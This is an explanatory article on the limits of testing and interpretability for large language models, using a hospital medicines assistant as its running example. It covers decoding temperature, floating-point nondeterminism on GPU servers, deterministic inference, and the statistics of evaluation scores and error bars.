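# How Far Testing and Interpretability Can Establish the Properties of Large Language Models

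## What would it take to establish a property of a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and produces a plausible continuation. Chatbots, coding tools and search assistants run on such models, and the people who deploy them want to know beforehand, for example, whether the answers will be right and how often one will be dangerous. Engineers check ordinary software by running it on chosen inputs, comparing the results with the correct ones, and by reading the code. Both methods work less well on language models, because their answers vary from one occasion to the next, often nobody has written down what a correct answer would be, and no one can read the numbers that determine most of their behaviour as instructions. A *property* of a model is a claim about its behaviour or workings that testers or analysts set out to establish, and different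 properties need quite different evidence.

Suppose a hospital gives its ward staff a medicines assistant built on a language model. A nurse types a question about a drug, and the assistant answers in a sentence or two. The hospital's one rule for the assistant is that it must never state a dose above the maximum listed for that drug in the hospital's printed medicines guide.

### From a prompt to an answer

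The text that goes into a model is the *prompt*. Software first cuts it into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For every token in that vocabulary the model computes a score, which says how well the token would continue the text so far, and a short formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

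*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T* is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks the next token. Suppose only two tokens are in the running, with scores of 3 and 1. At a temperature of 1 they get probabilities of about 88% and 12%; at 0.5, about 98% and 2%. As the temperature falls towards zero, the top-scoring token takes everything. Always choosing the most probable token is *greedy decoding*, which engineers also call temperature zero.

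The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end. An answer of a hundred tokens takes a hundred choices, each of which depends on the ones before it, so a different choice early on can change the rest of the answer.

Ben Zorn and Emery Berger, writing in Computer Architecture Today in 2024, compare this loop with a conventional processor. The prompt corresponds to the program counter, which marks the processor's place in its code, and generating a token corresponds to executing the next instruction. The comparison is useful but omits the code, whose closest equivalent in a language model is the *weights*, often billions of numbers that the model uses to compute scores from the tokens by multiplication and addition. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights during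 *training*. It runs the model over a very large body of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts each weight to make that token more probable. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights again by continuing this process on a smaller, more selective collection, such as answers that people have written or rated.

A *system prompt* is text that the deployer places ahead of the user's message, and it does not change the model's weights. The hospital would put its rule about maximum doses there. The model receives the rule as tokens in the same stream as the nurse's question and any page of the guide that the software supplies, so the rule is an instruction in a weaker sense than a line of code is. Zorn and Berger point out that software built on a language model cannot easily distinguish its task from commands hidden in a document. Exploiting this weakness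 is called *prompt injection*.

### What ordinary testing takes for granted

The same hospital might also own a small conventional program that calculates doses of a drug given at 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, up to a maximum of 1,000 mg. Its central line takes the smaller of 15 times the weight and 1,000. A tester checks that 40 kg gives 600 mg and 80 kg gives 1,000 mg, tries a weight or two near the point where the maximum starts to apply, and is more or less done.

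This small number of tests is convincing because of what else we know about the calculator. A *specification* gives the right dose for every weight. Simple arithmetic can serve as the *test oracle*, which is whatever decides whether an output is correct. The same input always gives the same output, so 40 kg will give 600 mg tomorrow too. Inputs fall into classes that the program treats alike. For example, it applies the same multiplication to every weight too low to reach the dose ceiling, so one or two of those weights can stand for all of them. Anyone can read the code and see that it returns the smaller of two numbers, one of which is 1,000, so the result never exceeds 1,000. The version also stays fixed, so the calculator used on the ward is the one that passed the tests.

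A language model makes each of these harder to rely on. The specification is less distinct, because a prompt both describes the task and alters the behaviour under test, as Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025) observe in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*. Oracles are scarce because a team that uses a ready-made model needs no labelled data for training and so usually has none for testing, according to Terragni (2026) in *From Untestable to Testable*. Repeating a test may not reproduce its result, since the same request can bring different answers even at temperature zero. A model that succeeds on one input may also fail on others of the same class. In *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson gave 22 models sets of programming problems that differed only in a parameter, such as the positions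 in a list between which to add up the even numbers, and found that the models solved only some of the problems in many of the sets.

Anyone with access to a language model's weights can print them out, but unlike readable code, the printout does not explain how the model works. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) likens building models to gardening and quotes the researcher Martin Wattenberg, who says he can water and weed a tomato plant without knowing how it works. The system being tested is also not fixed. According to Dobslaw and colleagues, changing the underlying model, the temperature or the wording of the prompt creates a new system under test, which may behave differently on the same input.

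### Four claims about one assistant

People who say that a system "works" or "is safe" can mean several things, and the hospital could make at least four claims about its rule:

- The answer that the assistant has just given is within the printed maximum.
- Fewer than one answer in ten thousand exceeds the maximum.
- No answer will ever exceed it.
- The assistant stays within the maximum because it takes the figure from the guide.

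Somebody with the guide open can check a single answer in seconds, and for some uses that is enough. But the check doesn't show whether the next answer will be right. It is also easy only because the guide prints a number. If the nurse had asked for a summary of a patient's history, several quite different summaries might have been acceptable. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness for *agents*, systems that act as well as answer, as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the tester has to accept a range of outputs and still catch the bad ones.

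Establishing a failure rate takes a sample and some statistics, and the rate means little unless the inputs it covers are specified. Nurses on a children's ward ask about different drugs from nurses in intensive care, so a rate of one wrong answer in ten thousand on one ward may not hold on the other. The distribution of inputs that a system meets in actual use is its *operational profile*, and any claim about a failure rate implicitly assumes one. The statistics must also account for differences in difficulty between questions and for variation between runs in the answers to the same question. In its report AI 800-3 (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argues for generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical models that can represent such sources of variation explicitly. Using data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, the report illustrates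 how this method can quantify the uncertainty of a score more precisely than current practice often does.

A single excessive dose disproves the claim that a system never gives one, but correct answers cannot prove the claim unless the tests cover every possible input. This has long been known about software in general. *Software Verification and Graph Similarity for Automated Evaluation of Students' Assignments* (2012) describes a student's program with a buffer overflow, an error in which the program writes beyond the memory set aside for it. Simple testing missed the bug, but a verification tool, which analyses the code itself, found it easily. One line of the dose calculator's code is enough to prove that it never gives an excessive dose, but the assistant contains no such line and its system prompt does not supply one.

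Engineers in dangerous industries often require a very low failure rate rather than a guarantee that failure will never happen. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The hospital could interpret its own rule this way, but it would then be making a claim about a rate and would need to state that rate.

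The claim about mechanism is about what causes the assistant's answers. Suppose the assistant gives the right maximum dose for every common drug. It might be copying the dose from the page of the guide in its prompt, or recalling it from training. The two sources will nearly always agree for these drugs, but they will differ when the hospital lowers a maximum. A tester can change a figure in the guide and see whether the answer changes to match. If it does, the answer depends on the guide. But to show what computation gets the figure from the guide into the answer, researchers have to look inside the network and intervene there, which is what *interpretability* research does.

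Establishing one of these claims does not establish the others. An assistant that copies from the guide may still sometimes get a digit wrong, so the claim about its mechanism can be true even if its error rate is too high. Either mechanism could also produce a low error rate.

### Validity, and two meanings of reliability

*Validity* is the extent to which evidence supports the claim that someone draws from it. It is a property of the inference rather than the test, so the same test can support one conclusion well and another badly. For example, a model's answers to a thousand questions about adult doses are decent evidence of how it would perform on adult wards but poor evidence of how it would perform on children's wards. *Construct validity* is the narrower notion of whether a test measures the ability it is named after. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which concerns deliberate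 attacks on AI systems, warns that using the same procedure on two systems is not enough to make a comparison valid, and is not always necessary.

*Reliability* has two meanings, and papers on AI use the word in both senses without distinguishing them. In measurement, reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree. In engineering, it is the probability that a thing works without failure, and NIST adopts an international standard that adds "for a given time interval, under given conditions". A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too high every morning is reliable in the measurement sense because its readings agree, even though they are all wrong.

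*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) gives a clinical example of scores that agree across runs but may not be valid. An AI judge scored rheumatology treatment plans on conformity with policy and alignment with evidence. Its scores from two runs had intraclass correlations of 0.83 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement, so they were fairly reliable, though the sample was only nineteen cases. The judge rated experts' plans higher than the AI's on policy but equal or lower on evidence, and the agreement between runs does not show whether either score tracks good care. Both scales also drew on the same guidelines, so both would miss any harm that the guidelines do not mention.

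The engineering sense has its own trap, which is to equate it with average accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues split the reliability of agents into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and they measure the consistency of outcomes over *N* tasks as

*C* = (1/*N*) Σₜ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

where *p*ₜ is the share of repeated runs in which the agent succeeds at task *t*. Take an agent that always solves half of its tasks and always fails the other half. Every *p*ₜ is 1 or 0, and *C* is 1. Another agent has an even chance on every task, and its *C* is 0. Both are right half the time, but only with the steady one can a user learn which jobs to hand over. The formula also gives full marks to an agent that fails every task every time. That is deliberate, since the measure is supposed to be independent of accuracy, but it means that *C* lies closer to agreement between measurements than to the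 probability of working without failure, for all that the framework comes from safety engineering.

Rabanser and colleagues applied their twelve measures to 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They left safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still have a good average score. The hospital's rule concerns that sort of rare event.

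*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses "reliability" in both senses. It builds on the same four dimensions and also covers whether a system that acts on the world or retains memory can recover from its errors and remain under control. It then examines the evaluations themselves, whose rankings can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the choice of judge. This is unreliability in the measurement sense, and any figure for reliability in the engineering sense is subject to it.

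### More testing, or a different kind of evidence?

Researchers approach this question from two starting points. The first is that a language model is an awkward piece of software that needs more and better testing. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) present the most careful version of this view in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*. They divide an application into a shell of conventional code, a layer that assembles prompts, and the model at the core. In the hospital's case, the shell would include the code that finds the right page of the guide and displays the answer, and established tests apply to that code unchanged. The conventional code deserves this attention because many faults arise between the layers, as when a formatting error in the shell produces a bad prompt, which then produces a bad answer. They reply to the objection that the core is unpredictable by arguing that testing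 is systematic observation, and that uncertainty makes observation more necessary.

Zorn and Berger also want users to find that AI software "just works", as conventional software does. They would achieve this partly by using conventional code to restrict which tokens a model may produce at each step. This can guarantee that an output is correctly formed or that a quotation occurs word for word in a given document. Such a guarantee could help the hospital by ensuring that every dose the assistant states is a quotation from the guide, but it could not ensure that the quotation concerns the right drug. Zorn and Berger themselves say that checking form is a small part of the problem.

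The other starting point is that comparing language models to software is misleading. *AI Is Not Software* (2024) argues this for a general audience, beginning from the fact that people who create software decide what they want it to do. The thesis is shaky as a claim about classification, since many ordinary programs use random numbers and many are unreadable in practice. But the argument about evidence does not depend on whether a model counts as software. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, observes that many conventional methods rely on comparing runs exactly, which variable output undermines. If a single run is one draw from a distribution, a single pass shows only that the model passed on that draw.

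Dobslaw and colleagues therefore want verdicts that combine repeated runs of the same input, using a rule that suits the requirement. A test for "the response should be polite" may pass if most runs are polite, but a test for a strict data format should fail on a single violation. In early 2025 they examined three popular open-source testing tools and found that none could combine repeated runs in this way.

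The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Ma and colleagues accept that the core of an application needs probabilistic evaluation instead of exact checks, and nobody on the other side proposes to stop testing. Neither camp has a settled method. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". The camps disagree about how much they expect from more of the same evidence. The testers are right that more runs on well-chosen questions will tighten an estimate of a failure rate. But the hospital required that the assistant never state an excessive dose. Under the strict rule of Dobslaw and colleagues, the assistant passes if no run in the batch states one, and that result covers only the runs in the batch.

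## Why does the same prompt give different answers?

A tester who sends the hospital's assistant the same question twenty times may get several different answers. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software picks each token partly at random. The deployer can switch that off by setting the temperature to zero. The rest comes from rounding in the arithmetic and persists even at that setting. Both are called *nondeterminism*, which means that the same request gives different outputs on different occasions.

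### Sampling on purpose

Suppose the assistant has written "Take the tablet with" and the candidates for the next token are "food" with a score of 2, "water" with 1 and "milk" with 0. The temperature formula turns these scores into the following probabilities.

| Temperature | food | water | milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

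To *sample* a token, the software lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draws a number in that range. At a temperature of 1, "food" covers 0 to 0.665 and "water" covers 0.665 to 0.910, so a draw of 0.70 picks "water". At a temperature of 0.5, "food" extends to 0.867, so the same draw picks "food". A temperature of exactly zero would require dividing by zero, so software usually treats that setting as a request for greedy decoding (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*).

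The draws normally come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that expands a starting number, the *seed*, into a sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Hydari and Iqbal provide code that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, on an ordinary processor and gives both the same seed. The two copies should sample identical text. With the same seed, sampling is therefore repeatable as long as the model computes the same probabilities each time, which it often doesn't do on a busy server.

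### How greedy decoding comes to vary

Computers store most fractional numbers in *floating point*, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. A machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. So (*a* + *b*) + *c* need not equal *a* + (*b* + *c*). In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He added the same eight numbers in many random orders and got 102 different totals.

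Every matrix multiplication in a language model involves long sums of products. Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores. To keep the cores busy, the server groups requests from different users into a *batch* and processes them together. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums. With a small one, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum across several cores and then combine the subtotals. This changes the order of addition, so the scores for a nurse's question can differ slightly between a busy afternoon and a quiet night.

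Usually the most likely token leads by enough that numerical differences between runs don't change which token ranks first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example where they did. In one run the model assigned 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have", and in another it assigned 46.65% to "have" and 46.64% to "know". Greedy decoding picks the most likely token, so the two runs chose different words and continued from different text.

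Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent 350 requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model one at a time, then repeated them with batching at six requests a second, stopping each answer at 512 tokens. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. After the first mismatch, though, most differed again almost immediately. A token-by-token comparison is a poor measure of differences in meaning, because it counts a harmless paraphrase as a mismatch.

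The risk of getting a different answer depends on how often the leading tokens have similar probabilities. When the choice is between two tokens and the gap between their scores shifts by a small amount *δ*, the probability *p* of one of them shifts by about *p*(1 − *p*)*δ*, which is 0.25*δ* when *p* is 50% but only about 0.01*δ* when it is 99%. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Beyond Reproducibility*, where they ran questions 50 times alongside randomly chosen other prompts on four types of GPU. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved, although the underlying scores varied by similar amounts.

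The size of the effect was also similar across models, including four versions of one model that ranged from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues infer that when one model's text varies more than another's, the likely reason is that it faces more close calls or writes longer answers. They suggest estimating the risk from the token probabilities of a single run. The hospital could use those probabilities to check whether the digits of a dose are among the close calls. The experiments used one GPU at a time and English exam questions, so the pattern may not hold for larger systems or other kinds of text.

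### Why thread timing is the wrong explanation

A common explanation is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and each adds its share to a running total as it finishes, so the order of addition changes at random. Programmers call this kind of addition an *atomic add*. Horace He quotes a version of this explanation from the paper by Yuan and colleagues and rejects it.

His reason is that the *forward pass*, the computation that turns the tokens into scores, contains no operation that needs atomic adds. Each core can usually be given complete sums to compute, and where the software does split a sum, it can combine the subtotals in a fixed order. He multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times and got the same result to the last bit. But a single row gave different results when he multiplied it alone than when he multiplied it as part of a larger matrix. Gond and colleagues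 also report that the GPU routines in the forward pass avoid atomic adds.

On this account, a server that received exactly the same set of requests would return identical answers. Each user controls only one request and can't see the others, so the effect of the server's load looks random to them. The same problem arises on other kinds of processor. A developer who believed the timing account would try to stop the cores from racing, which wouldn't help if they weren't racing. The correction doesn't affect the measurements by Yuan and colleagues, who changed the batch size and the hardware directly.

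### What rounding can do to a benchmark score

Yuan and colleagues ran four models under twelve configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They used greedy decoding, so in theory every configuration should have given the same answers. They also repeated the tests in different number formats. *Bfloat16*, a common choice for running models, stores each number in 16 bits and uses 7 of them for the fraction, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format. Seven bits give between two and three decimal digits of precision. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve configurations, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems.

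| Model | AIME'24, bfloat16 | AIME'24, 32-bit | MATH500, bfloat16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24 is larger than many of the differences on which published claims of progress rest, but it amounts to a little under three problems, because the test has only 30, each worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. The two DeepSeek models are *reasoning models*, which write out long workings before they answer, and Yuan and colleagues let them produce up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the other two models. The longer outputs give far more chances for a close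 choice between tokens to turn out differently.

All four models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the paper doesn't test any above 70 billion. The texts can also differ even when the standard deviation is zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the model with the 9.15 still gave answers that diverged somewhere on 24% of the problems in the hardest programming set. The higher precision makes the rounding errors smaller, so they flip a token less often, but the order of addition can still change.

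Yuan and colleagues argue that rounding also adds noise to scores that average many sampled answers. Their evidence for this is mixed. With 16 samples per AIME problem, one reasoning model's scores had a spread of 1.72 points across configurations in bfloat16, but the spread was still 1.18 in 32-bit, where rounding should hardly matter. With 64 samples, the spread was larger in 32-bit than in bfloat16, at 0.74 points against 0.37. Ordinary sampling error, which error bars are meant to capture, probably accounts for much of the spread.

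### Making a server repeat itself, and the price

Horace He's remedy is *batch-invariant* computation, in which the software adds the numbers behind each result in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, this means dividing up the work the same way for every batch. *Attention*, the operation through which a model draws on earlier tokens, is harder to make batch-invariant because its sums grow with the length of the text. Software normally splits those sums into however many parts will keep the cores busy, so it might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 one time and two parts of 500 another. He fixes the size of the parts instead, so that 1,000 tokens always become, for example, three parts of 256 and one of 232.

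To test the remedy, He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. Before the fix, the model gave 80 distinct answers, the most frequent of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so this first split didn't affect accuracy. The 992 must have split again later, since no single answer appeared more than 78 times. With the batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 answers were identical.

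Estimates of how much determinism slows a model down differ widely, partly because some report extra time and others report lost output. In He's speed test, a server using vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. His first deterministic version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42. The improved version thus took 62% more time than the original, which means it produced 38% less text per second. Gond and colleagues tested the deterministic mode of SGLang, a similar program, and saw output fall by 56%, from 931 tokens a second to about 415. For matrix multiplication alone, He reports a loss of about 20%, whereas Gond and colleagues measured 63% with his routines on the matrix sizes of an 8-billion-parameter model. The slowdown depends on the implementation and the workload.

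In the test where output fell by 56%, only one of eleven requests needed a repeatable answer, but all eleven slowed down. Gond and colleagues propose making only selected requests deterministic. The server first generates tokens as fast as usual. If a request needs a repeatable answer, the server then recomputes a short run of recent tokens in a group of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If the tokens agree, the server releases them to the user. Otherwise, it goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. In their tests, more than half of the requests never needed this correction. Yuan and colleagues instead propose storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32. This uses 34% less memory than working in 32 bits throughout, and it makes divergence rare but still possible.

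A server may also change more than the batch size between runs. It may process a long prompt in pieces, or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same words. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, therefore define determinism for the whole system. Their definition requires scores to match to the last bit at every position when the model, set-up, prompt and random-number state are the same. In September 2026, they tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against this definition. On a Llama model, vLLM's mode matched in every comparison, but one version of SGLang's mode matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between scores computed token by token and scores computed for the same text in one go. On a small Gemma model, all four deterministic configurations had mismatches in every category of test.

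Qin and colleagues point out that mismatched scores are not necessarily a bug, and most such differences would not change the chosen token. Their system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It has a partly machine-checked proof that relies on several assumptions, including that the compiler for the GPU code is correct. Vosti is faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes when most of the work is generating text, but slower than both programs' ordinary modes.

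### Does determinism hide what a tester should measure?

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) object to making determinism the default goal. They argue that a language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and that returning one fixed answer to each prompt hides this distribution. Suppose that on one question the assistant has a 1% chance of choosing a token that leads to an excessive dose. Greedy decoding always takes the likelier token, so the tester never sees the failure. Three hundred sampled answers would contain about three such failures, and the version used on the ward would fail at the same rate if it samples. Joshi and colleagues would prefer developers to keep the frequencies of different outcomes stable across seeds, hardware and server load, and to keep the meaning stable even when the wording varies.

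This is a good argument against testing with one greedy answer per prompt, but a much weaker one against deterministic servers. A deterministic server can still sample, so the tester can choose three hundred seeds, look at the spread of answers, and then rerun the seed that gave the excessive dose. The definition by Qin and colleagues allows this, because it holds the random-number state fixed along with the prompt. Joshi and colleagues themselves accept that bit-for-bit repetition is extremely valuable for debugging, regression tests and some scientific audits.

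Suppose a nurse reports that the assistant recommended twice the maximum dose, but a developer sends the same prompt again and gets a correct answer. Unless the developer can replay the original run, she can't tell whether the fault lay in the prompt, in the page of the guide that the software supplied, or in a near-tie between possible next tokens that server load tipped the wrong way. Hydari and Iqbal recommend seeded runs as a diagnostic control for cases like this, and also recommend measuring behaviour in actual use as a distribution.

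To replay an answer, a developer needs a deterministic server, hardware and software that match the original run, and a record of the full prompt, settings, seed and model version. A hospital that rents its model from a provider may control little of this. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI offers customers a seed and an identifier for its system's configuration, but promises only "mostly consistent" results.

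Hatta goes further in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), arguing that because nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, the only available audit is to check that the declared inputs produce the declared outputs. He applies this chiefly to training, where an outsider would try to rebuild the same weights from the same data and code. A successful check would be good evidence that a company had described its model's origins truthfully. But testing the model's behaviour is also a form of audit, and it bears more directly on whether the model's answers are right.

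### Consistently wrong answers

Qin and colleagues state that their definition of determinism does not require answers to be correct. A server that recommended the same excessive dose to every nurse would satisfy it. The guarantee also applies only to identical prompts, so a nurse who words the question differently may get a different answer.

A model that answers consistently can still often be wrong. For *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues asked models each question in a multiple-choice general-knowledge test ten times. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.3, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters was consistent on 98% of the questions, but it was consistently wrong on 18% of all the questions.

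Disagreement between runs can warn a tester that a weaker model's answers may be wrong. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was consistent on 53% of the questions at the same temperature, and 81% of those consistent answers were right. When Pinhanez and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.7, it was consistent on only 25% of the questions, but 93% of those answers were right. Raising the temperature barely helped with the larger model. Even at a temperature of 1, it gave the same wrong answer at least nine times out of ten on 16% of the questions, and a tester could find those errors only by knowing the right answers.

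## How far can a test score be trusted when answers vary?

Suppose the hospital's testers write 200 questions about doses and ask the assistant each one once. It gets 180 right, a score of 90%. If they ran the same test tomorrow, the score might be 88% or 91%, because the assistant would answer some questions differently. This variation is called *prediction noise*. The score would also vary with a different, equally good set of 200 questions, because some of those would be harder or easier. This is called *data noise*, and rerunning the first 200 questions doesn't reduce it.

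### Splitting the variance

Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that the assistant answers question *i* correctly on any one run, whether its answers vary because of sampling or because of rounding on a busy server. Let *p̄* be the average of these chances over all the questions that the testers might have written. A tester who picks one question at random and runs it once scores 1 with probability *p̄* and 0 otherwise. The *variance* of that result, which is its average squared distance from the mean, is *p̄*(1 − *p̄*), and it has two parts:

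*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = mean of (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)² + mean of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

The first part is the data variance, *D*, which measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this assistant. The second is the prediction variance, *P*, which measures how much its answers to the same question vary. *D* equals the mean of *p*ᵢ² minus *p̄*², and *P* equals *p̄* minus the mean of *p*ᵢ². When they are added, the mean of *p*ᵢ² cancels, leaving *p̄* − *p̄*². This is a case of the law of total variance.

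A test with *N* questions and *K* runs of each averages over both kinds of noise. If the questions are independent draws and the runs are independent too, then

variance of the score = (*D* + *P*/*K*) / *N*

Adding questions reduces both parts of the variance, but adding runs reduces only *P*. The square root of the variance is the *standard error*, roughly how far the score typically falls from the score that unlimited questions of the same kind would give.

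At 90% accuracy, *D* and *P* add up to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Suppose prediction noise makes up 60% of this, so *P* is 0.054 and *D* is 0.036. An assistant that always answers 156 of the questions correctly and has a 55% chance of answering each of the other 44 correctly would come close to these figures. The standard errors, in percentage points, are then as follows.

| Runs per question | Standard error for questions of this kind | Standard error for these 200 questions only |
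|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| No limit | 1.3 | 0 |

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. After one run, the interval is about 86% to 94%, and more runs could narrow it only to about 87% to 93%. The testers could get that narrower interval by writing 500 questions and running each once.

The last column applies only if the testers care about just these 200 questions. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat the two columns as answers to different questions. They add that a claim about other questions assumes the tasks are independent draws from one population, which may be untrue if the testers chose them deliberately. For example, if a pharmacist picks 200 drugs because they are confusing, the test questions are not a representative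 sample of what nurses ask.

Much current advice comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which recommends printing the standard error beside every score and warns against lowering the temperature just to get rid of prediction noise. On a true-or-false test where a model's chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *D* is 1/12 and *P* is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest. *P* falls to zero but *D* triples to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and repeating the questions can no longer reduce any of it. In a second example, where the chances lie between 1/3 and 1, lowering the temperature to zero also raises the average score from 67% to 75%. If the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, Miller suggests using the model's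 probability for the right letter, which gives *p*ᵢ without sampling.

### Answers that are not independent

If a tester treats the 1,000 answers from five runs of 200 questions as independent results, the standard error is about 0.9 points. That is too small for a claim about questions of this kind in general, where the table gives 1.5, and too large for a claim about these 200 questions, where it gives 0.7.

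*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) had 16 models attempt 99 recent programming problems five times with each of two prompts, at a temperature of 0.3. Intervals that pooled all the runs were typically about half as wide as they should have been for estimating scores on new problems, and about twice as wide as they should have been for scores on the same 99 problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

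The standard error can also grow when questions are related. If the hospital's 200 questions consist of five about each of 40 drugs, an assistant that has the wrong figure for one drug may miss all five. If answers about the same drug have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the score triples (1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3), and the standard error rises from 2.1 points to 3.7. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage. Miller calculated that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error for Anthropic models on this test.

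### How much repetition helps

The variance with one run is 1 + *P*/*D* times the variance with unlimited runs, so repetition can reduce the variance by at most this factor. For the assistant, the factor is 1 + 0.054/0.036 = 2.5, which would narrow a confidence interval by 37%. Zhou and colleagues measured much lower ratios. Across the 14 models with comparable settings, the median was 1.34, so unlimited runs would narrow the typical interval by only 14%, and the largest reduction would be 23%. On about 80% of the problems, the models either passed all five runs or failed all five, which left little variation for repetition to average out.

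By this standard, the 60% share assumed for the assistant is high, since the median in these measurements corresponds to about 25%. But Zhou and colleagues tested only one benchmark at one fairly low temperature, and they expect a higher ceiling on tests with more problems of middling difficulty. The hospital would have to measure its own split, for which Zhou and colleagues suggest that two or three runs are enough. To estimate *P*, the testers multiply the share of runs that were right on each question by the share that were wrong, multiply the result by *K*/(*K* − 1) to correct for the small number of runs, and average over all questions. They then subtract *P*/*K* from the variance of the questions' average scores to get *D*.

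Each new question also costs money, because somebody has to write and check it. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs that gives the most precision for a fixed budget as √(*P c* / *D*), where *c* is the cost of a new question divided by the cost of one run. If a pharmacist's time makes a new question 24 times as expensive as a run, the assistant's figures give √(1.5 × 24) = 6 runs. Zhou and colleagues call the formula illustrative, since real costs vary from question to question.

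### Comparing two models on the same questions

Repetition is more useful for finding out which of two models is better. In the simplest comparison, a tester adds the variances of the two scores. If both models answered the same questions, the tester can instead use a *paired comparison*, subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question. A hard question tends to lower both results, so much of its effect cancels in the subtraction and the data noise shrinks. Pairing doesn't reduce the prediction noise, because the two models' random choices are independent, but averaging several runs does.

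*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applied paired comparison to every pair of models on many benchmarks, more than 100,000 pairs in total. Where models had answered each question several times, it split the noise for each pair into prediction noise and data noise. Paired prediction noise was usually larger than paired data noise at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, but smaller on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, at a temperature of 0.2. Wang thinks the same questions are hard for current models because they are trained on similar data with similar methods.

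HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows how much the method of comparison matters. Wang gives these approximate figures for two models that each solve about half the problems.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4 points | 8 points |
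| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
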